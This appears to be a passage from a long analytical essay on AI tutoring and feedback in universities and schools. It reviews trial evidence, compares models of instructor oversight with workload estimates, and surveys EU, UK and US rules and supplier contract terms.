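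Using the assistant is unlikely to have caused all of this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If it harmed only its users, they would have had to lose an average of 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, to produce the overall drop, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%. With only 15 instructors in each group, differences between instructors could also have had a large influence.

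Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, told Palmer in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (2026), "We don't have clear findings." The university has not yet offered the assistant to the whole campus.

The trial is more useful as evidence of what students ask for. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work, although the researchers call it a tutor. In a survey, students who had used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. This is only a correlation, but if students do ask the assistant instead of their instructors, the instructors lose one of their best ways to find out what a class has misunderstood.

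Instructors can recover some of that information from the AI's records. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with 25 instructors who had built AI tools for their own courses. About one in six said they used the chat logs to see where students were struggling. But instructors still have to act on the information. In one school experiment in the Stanford review, teachers got AI summaries of their classes' assignments, including common gaps in knowledge. More students then started and completed their assignments, but their scores did not improve.

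### Answering for the result

Someone also has to decide whether an AI tool is good enough to use. One instructor in the 19-university trial tested the planned AI agents and found their answers too inaccurate. The instructor had no time to improve the agents, so students never received them. Checking individual comments later would have been less effective.

It makes sense for the person who chooses the system and writes its instructions to be responsible for the feedback it sends. Otherwise, people may blame a TA who had no say in either, much as Green warned could happen to front-line workers.

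### AI with a human tutor and AI alone

The Stanford review gives the broadest view of how human and AI help compare. It covers 52 studies with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in the March edition. Forty-two concern AI for students and 12 AI for educators, with two in both groups. Most of the newer studies of students took place in colleges.

Some AI tutors and practice tools that work directly with students improved learning, while others did no better than ordinary materials. A few gains lasted up to a week, but the review found no evidence on whether they last much longer. Results for AI that supports educators depend on the kind of support. Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors, helped the students of weaker tutors most, while the general assistant in Turkey lowered scores among the students of weaker teachers.

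Walker and colleagues suggest that the tools, the tasks and the expertise needed to use the AI's output may explain the difference. A tutor who receives a suggestion about one student's mistake can compare it with the conversation on the screen. A teacher who asks for a set of lecture notes has much more to judge, and a weak teacher may be less able to do so.

The case for involving a person every time is weaker for written feedback than for tutoring. The review describes an experiment in German secondary schools that found no significant difference between the effects of AI and teacher feedback on students' revisions or later writing. In an American experiment, college learners gained about as much from live AI feedback as from comments educators wrote in advance, and they rated the AI feedback as clearer and more motivating. However, comments written in advance can't respond to the individual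 student, so the second experiment didn't compare AI with the best feedback an instructor could give.

### Three views of the instructor's role

Some educators want a person to approve everything. EdSurge's guests use the phrase "teacher in the loop" for a teacher who is there to catch what the AI misses. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring*, a Stanford guide for school leaders, advises them to "Prioritize AI that supports tutors, not substitutes them". Neither source demands that a person read every comment, but the Eedi trials show how that would work in practice.

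The trials of approval support part of this view. Mahinpei and colleagues found that TAs with AI drafts gave more feedback. Human tutors also fixed problems of pacing and tone that an error check would probably have missed. But human reviewers don't always contribute much. The Turkish teachers mostly accepted the AI's materials with little revision, and automation bias makes TAs likely to do the same when they have hundreds of comments to approve. Practice may not make the work quicker either. The researcher behind the word-problem study told EdSurge that adapting ChatGPT's output took no less effort after three years, even with training.

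A second group wants instructors to design the system and handle the cases it can't. Li and colleagues argue for "instructors empowered to design and refine AI solutions for their own classrooms", and have the best evidence for any of the three views. Their trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors proposed an AI tool for their own course, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to get one immediately or a term later. Most tools were for tutoring, practice or finding course materials, though some gave formative feedback.

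The tools raised scores on supervised exams by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes (0.02 to 0.51). The tools had no detectable effect on engagement or satisfaction. For the learning analysis, the researchers excluded classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent students from using AI. This was sensible, but they had not planned it in advance.

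The 19-university trial doesn't show that a tool works better because the instructor designed it, since the comparison classes, which were waiting their turn, had no such tool. That claim rests on a comparison with studies of ready-made tools, such as the one in Maryland. The Maryland instructors also had some control. They could choose the course materials and switch the assistant from giving answers to guiding students, but only two had it in guiding mode at the end of the term. Giving instructors settings to change may therefore not be enough. Instructors in the 19-university trial had to write a proposal, and they had workshops, regular video meetings and technical help.

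The trial also did not test the second half of this view, the handling of exceptions. A course that takes this approach needs a way to recognise exceptions, and the automatic checks described earlier miss many errors.

The third view is that AI may act alone on low-stakes practice. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* takes a cautious version of this view, describing AI-led software as promising for "supplemental practice" but not as a replacement for intensive human tutoring. Ennion similarly supports using AI tutors when one-to-one help from a person is unavailable, but never to replace teachers.

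The experiment by Fischer and colleagues supports this view. The Khanmigo trial supports it more weakly, since a programme that cost about $15 per student per year produced small gains, but its users had a teacher in the room and a fixed time to practise. Skipping or misunderstanding ten weeks of exercises matters, even if any single exercise may be low-stakes. The students most likely to need help may also be the least likely to ask for it, and instructors who leave practice entirely to AI might not notice them until the exam.

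### One course of 800 students

Suppose an instructor and a team of TAs teach 800 students. There are ten weekly exercises, each with one AI comment per student, and one draft essay that students revise for a grade. Forty students fall badly behind, and students dispute 80 comments. The following times are assumptions, in line with those used earlier where possible:

- two minutes to check a comment on an exercise
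- 15 minutes to read an essay and approve or edit the comments on it
- 40 minutes to review a failing student's work and meet the student
- 10 minutes to settle a dispute

| Case | A person approves everything | Instructor designs, staff handle exceptions | AI acts alone on practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly exercises | TAs read all 8,000 comments: 267 h | instructor writes and tests criteria, TAs read 896 comments held back: 50 h | AI sends every comment, TAs check 590 afterwards: 20 h |
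| Draft essay | TAs read every essay and approve the comments: 200 h | instructor writes and tests the rubric, TAs take 160 essays: 50 h | not practice, so TAs approve the comments: 200 h |
| Failing students | TAs meet all 40: 27 h | software alerts staff, who meet all 40: 27 h | staff meet all 40, if they notice them: 27 h |
| Disputed comments | a second TA decides: 13 h | instructor or TA decides and looks for a shared cause: 13 h | TA decides: 13 h |
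| Total | 507 h | 140 h | 260 h |

For the exercises, the design column includes two hours per exercise for the instructor to write criteria and test them on old answers. It is also based on using the automatic checker from the earlier example, which holds back 11.2% of comments. In the last column, TAs check 59 comments per exercise, the audit sample given earlier for a 5% error rate. A careful instructor who used the checker would also have this sample checked, which would take another 20 hours.

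The third view doesn't settle how the course should handle the essay draft. The draft is ungraded, but students use the comments to write a graded version, so most people would not call it low-stakes practice. The table assumes that a TA approves the comments. If the instructor instead wrote a detailed rubric and TAs read only the essays that seemed weak or that the AI was unsure about, the third column's total would fall from 260 to 110 hours. The design column assumes that TAs would read 160 essays, which is a guess, and includes ten hours for the rubric. The risk is that the 160 would not include fluent essays that contain serious misunderstandings.

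Under all three views, a failing student needs help from a person. LA School Report describes a school district that tells its teachers that any intervention "has to come from a human teacher", and the evidence on motivation gives that rule some support. The views differ mainly in who notices that the student is failing. Having TAs approve AI comments may not help much, because a TA working from a shared queue may see a student's first failed exercise but not the next two. An alert after three failed or missing exercises would be more reliable and take almost no staff time. A course that lets AI give feedback on practice work without approval should have the same alert, because the AI could otherwise keep sending sound hints to a student who has stopped reading them.

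Disputed comments should go to someone who can judge them fairly. Under the approval view, the TA who approved the comment has a reason to defend it, so a different person should decide. Under any view, the AI shouldn't settle the dispute, since it could easily repeat its mistake. The instructor should also see every dispute that a student wins, in case other comments share the same fault. Fixing a shared fault would take longer than the ten minutes in the table.

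The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If TAs could check an exercise comment properly in one minute, the approval total would fall from 507 hours to about 373, still well over twice the 140 hours for the design view. Over a 15-week semester, 507 hours is about 34 hours of work a week and 140 hours is about nine.

The 367-hour difference between those two totals would give each of the 40 failing students about nine more hours with a TA. On the evidence so far, that is probably a better use of the time than reading thousands of mostly sound comments on exercises. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring programmes at about 0.3 standard deviations, though many of those programmes are much more intensive than this. The students would get this help only if the department kept paying for the TAs' time, which it might not do if it adopted AI feedback to save money.

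## What laws and school authorities require

As of December 2026, the rules in Europe and the United States mostly allow departments to have staff read fewer AI comments, provided the comments don't count towards a grade. The rules are generally stricter about AI marks than about AI feedback. None of the rules described here sets the share of comments a person must read or the share of errors that person must catch.

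### When the EU treats a system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, assign students to a level, detect cheating in tests or evaluate learning outcomes. This last group includes those that evaluate outcomes "used to steer the learning process", as Limante (2026) quotes the Act in *AI in Education*.

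The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit that phrase to evaluations that feed into a grade, a qualification or a similar decision about a student's education. Read literally, the phrase could also cover a lot of ungraded feedback. For example, an AI tutor that finds a student hasn't understood fractions and offers more practice has evaluated an outcome and used it to steer learning.

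The table applies the draft to some of the uses described earlier.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| comments on ungraded weekly exercises | no |
| a tutor that makes practice harder or easier | no |
| an alert to staff when a student falls behind | no |
| proposed marks for a quiz that counts, confirmed by a TA | yes |
| progress reports that the teacher also uses for grades | yes |

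The TA's confirmation in the fourth case makes no difference because, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, human oversight does not change a system's purpose or area of use. The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* asks the Commission to distinguish more clearly between systems that make decisions and those that support assessors. The request is reasonable for software that looks for inconsistent marking, which the draft already exempts. It is less convincing for software that proposes marks, because a TA who accepts nearly all of them leaves the decision to the software.

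A course could fall into the last case unexpectedly, since the same software becomes high-risk once a teacher uses its reports for grading. The Princeton trial came close to this, because some drafts made TAs reconsider grades they had already given. If a course let TAs change those grades, the drafts would affect marks.

Such a course might still qualify for an exemption. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives several, including one for systems that improve work a person has already completed. The exemptions don't apply to systems that profile students, that is, use personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The Commission expects profiling to be common among the education systems on the list.

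The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission plans to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. Anyone running a course that relies on the exclusion of ungraded feedback should therefore check that the final text still includes it.

### What the EU requires of providers and schools

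The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, usually the company that sells the system, and the deployer, here the school or university. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

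Under Article 26, the school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system makes or helps make decisions about students, the school must tell them.

These duties leave "effective" oversight largely undefined. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. The Act also sets no minimum time or maximum workload for a TA confirming AI marks. It is much more exact about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

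A university whose staff turn a general-purpose chatbot into a grading system can also become a provider, even if it sells nothing. It may then take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help in such cases by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these requirements if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

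The same regulation delayed the high-risk duties for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A state university that buys a grading system in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years before the duties apply. The regulation doesn't settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, though it probably should when the new model gives different marks.

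Two lighter duties already cover ungraded feedback. The first is to support AI literacy by helping staff understand the systems they work with. The July amendment weakened this duty, and schools don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short training session for TAs might be enough, even if nobody tests whether they can recognise a wrong comment.

The second duty is transparency. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The transparency rules have generally applied since 2 August 2026 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*), and the Commission published guidance on them in July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*).

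This clearly covers an AI tutor, but a written comment on an exercise may not count as a conversation with the AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but students won't necessarily see a label. A course should therefore tell students which comments come from AI, even if the Act doesn't clearly require it.

The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor can't legally use a webcam to judge whether a student is frustrated, something human tutors seem to do better.

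### Decisions made only by software

EU data protection law limits automated decisions whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Where a school relies on consent or a contract, a student can still explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.

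A hint on a practice exercise is very unlikely to have such an effect, but failing a required course could. A university that lets software decide who fails would therefore need to qualify for one of the exceptions and have a person hear students' challenges.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. Guidance from EU data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight, not a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to an AI mark that TAs almost never change.

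This gives a clearer test than Article 14 for a decision about one student. Someone has to consider that student's case and be able to reach a different result. Auditing a sample of marks doesn't give the other students a human decision.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier to use automated decisions, except where they involve sensitive data such as health information. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". People can still challenge significant automated decisions and ask for a person to intervene, so how much checking counts as meaningful matters there too.

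### Standards and tutoring plans in England

England has standards for the products schools buy. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, which the department updated in January 2026, are mainly for developers and suppliers. They are government expectations, although some overlap with legal duties such as data protection. Several would help a course find and correct errors:

- Products for learners should record prompts and responses.
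- Suppliers should test new versions and models for safety before releasing them.
- Suppliers should have a formal complaints mechanism for safety issues.
- Products should perform consistently as intended.

The standards set no maximum error rate and don't require a teacher to read AI comments. The complaints mechanism is for safety problems with the software, which may not include a polite but false explanation of a quartile.

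They are also written more clearly for AI tutors than for feedback generators. The section on recording prompts applies to "learner-facing products" and lists four types, including tutors and writing aids, but not the category for marking and feedback tools. The list is not exhaustive, so a tool that sends comments straight to students should still be covered. A supplier could argue that the section does not cover a tool whose drafts go only to teachers, although an instructor investigating a fault would need the same records from either kind of tool.

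Under the standards, an AI tutor should by default begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student makes a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often students try to get it to do their thinking for them. Because the evidence on hints is mixed, a fixed default may not suit every task, but the standards allow exceptions, such as when students review earlier material.

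The department also plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that companies will develop the tools with teachers and that schools will get them by the end of 2027. The department estimates that the tools could support up to 450,000 pupils in years 9 to 11 (mostly aged 13 to 16) annually. It promises to "robustly test" them but hasn't made clear how involved human teachers and tutors will be.

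The department justified the plan with research by the Education Endowment Foundation, in which one-to-one tuition sped up learning by about five months on average. The tutors in those studies were people, and the foundation's head, Becky Francis, said the evidence on AI tutoring "is in its infancy". A test of whether the tools are accurate and safe would not show whether they produce similar gains without a human tutor.

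Pupils and parents may not always know when a product contains AI. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether schools and parents had to be told about AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace for Education, and whether they had to consent to them. The education minister Olivia Bailey replied by pointing to the product safety standards, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026).

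In a 2024 policy statement, Ofqual, which regulates qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, ruled out using AI as the sole marker of students' work because Ofqual's rules require human judgment. This doesn't cover comments on classwork, and Ofqual doesn't regulate the degrees that universities award.

University students in England and Wales can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator after using their university's own procedure. The office can examine whether the university followed its rules and treated the student fairly, but by law it can't review academic judgment, which its guidance defines as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. An AI comment that no academic has read would therefore seem to be open to review. If so, an academic's approval could make the comment harder to challenge, because the university could defend it as an expert's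 opinion. This is an inference from the definition, and the office has not taken this position.

### Bans and large deployments in the United States

American school districts have reached very different conclusions. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), New York City has suspended student use of generative AI up to 8th grade for the 2026–27 school year. The suspension affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. Exceptions include assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools for multilingual learners.

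Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots. Edia, for example, coaches students through maths problems for no more than 20 minutes a week, and Quill helps them read closely and support claims with evidence for up to 15 minutes. Students must use all the tools under the "direct supervision of a trained educator".

The announcement doesn't define that supervision. In a class of 30, a teacher who spent the full 20 minutes reading Edia's conversations would have 40 seconds for each student. The teacher can notice who is stuck or has stopped working, but can't check every message. The city's rule therefore puts a person in the room but, unlike the Eedi trial, doesn't require approval of each message.

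The rules on AI-assisted feedback are less clear. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that, according to a presentation by city officials, teachers would not be allowed to use AI for grading. The mayor's announcement allows them to use it for planning and operational tasks. If AI writes a comment on an ungraded draft and the teacher edits it, that is not clearly grading, planning or an operational task.

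Enforcement is also uncertain. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not named the programs, and had little hard data on how much AI schools were using. A district that doesn't know which of its software contains AI will struggle to find out who received faulty AI feedback.

Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, also adopted a moratorium on student AI use in September, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026). By contrast, Miami-Dade in Florida has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to the research funder Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum number in all of New York's pilots combined. Gemini is a general assistant,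 whereas New York's pilots use particular tools for set tasks and, in most cases, for limited times.

Some states require a human instructor but do not require that person to review each AI-generated comment. A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person. An Illinois law passed in 2025 bars community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in a course. Under either law, a qualified instructor could let AI send students feedback on practice work without reading it.

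### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules on checking, disclosure, complaints and liability. The New York column covers only what the city announced in September.

| | EU, AI that affects grades | EU, ungraded feedback | England | New York high school pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | trained staff with authority to override | no one specified | a human marker for regulated exams, no one specified for comments | a trained educator |
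| How much | "effective" oversight, no number | not specified | not specified for comments | "direct supervision", no number |
| What students must be told | that the system is used in decisions about them | that a tutor is AI, unless obvious | how the product uses their data, and about significant automated decisions | not stated |
| How to complain | to the regulator, or by contesting an automated decision | usually through the school | to the supplier about safety, or through the school or university | not stated |
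| Who is liable | provider and school, each for its own duties | depends on contracts and national law | depends on contracts and general law | not stated |

None of these rules would prevent a course from using automatic checks, audit samples or student reports for practice feedback. Once AI affects a grade, approval by a trained TA could satisfy both Article 14 and Article 22, provided the TA really considers the student's work and can change the mark. An automatic check alone would not provide human oversight under either article.

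Article 14 does not require a person to review every output, so regular audits of a sample by staff who can stop the system might be enough for some uses. They would not be enough under Article 22 if the software alone decided whether a student failed, unless one of the exceptions applied. Auditing a sample of AI-marked exams would also break Ofqual's rule if no person had marked the rest.

Students also have a stronger right to complain about grades than about practice feedback. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. In the United States, the federal student records law, FERPA, lets students or their parents inspect education records and ask for inaccurate ones to be corrected, but they cannot use it to dispute the grade a teacher chose to give. A student who receives a wrong hint in a practice exercise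 usually has no outside body to complain to.

Students are even less likely to get compensation for a wrong hint. Breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the money doesn't go to students. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover defective software that causes injury, damages property or destroys data, but not lower exam scores. American courts have generally refused to hear claims that poor teaching left a student less educated.

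### What to put in the contract

Because the rules cover practice feedback only lightly, a school has to get much of its protection from its supplier contract. The terms below would support the records, reruns and recalls described earlier. Their time limits are suggestions.

| Subject | What to ask for | What the rules already provide |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | full prompts, comments and model versions, kept until students can no longer appeal | six months for high-risk systems in the EU, recording of prompts and responses in England's standards |
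| Model changes | 30 days' notice and access to the old version during testing | testing by the supplier in England, no clear right to notice |
| Errors | a warning to every customer when one of them finds a shared fault | EU duties to report serious incidents, which would rarely cover a wrong comment |
| Corrections | help finding and contacting every affected student | no specific duty |
| Testing | permission to plant errors and publish the results | access for testing in some EU cases |

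Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. A student who receives a wrong comment in October and fails an exam in May might not connect the two until the logs are gone.

The most important gap in these requirements is notice of model changes. England's standards require suppliers to state any change in a product's intended uses, but a new model may have the same uses as the old one. Without notice, an instructor wouldn't know when to rerun the old submissions. A supplier that buys its model from another company may not control the timing, so the school should ask how much warning the supplier gets.

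Sharing reports of errors becomes more important as deployments grow. If all 450,000 pupils in England's planned programme used the same tutor, a fault that gave 1% of them a wrong explanation would affect 4,500 pupils. England has roughly 3,400 state secondary schools, so that is one or two pupils per school on average. If 4% of those pupils reported the problem, there would be 180 reports, nearly all from different schools. Each would look like an isolated mistake unless the supplier or the department collected them in one place.
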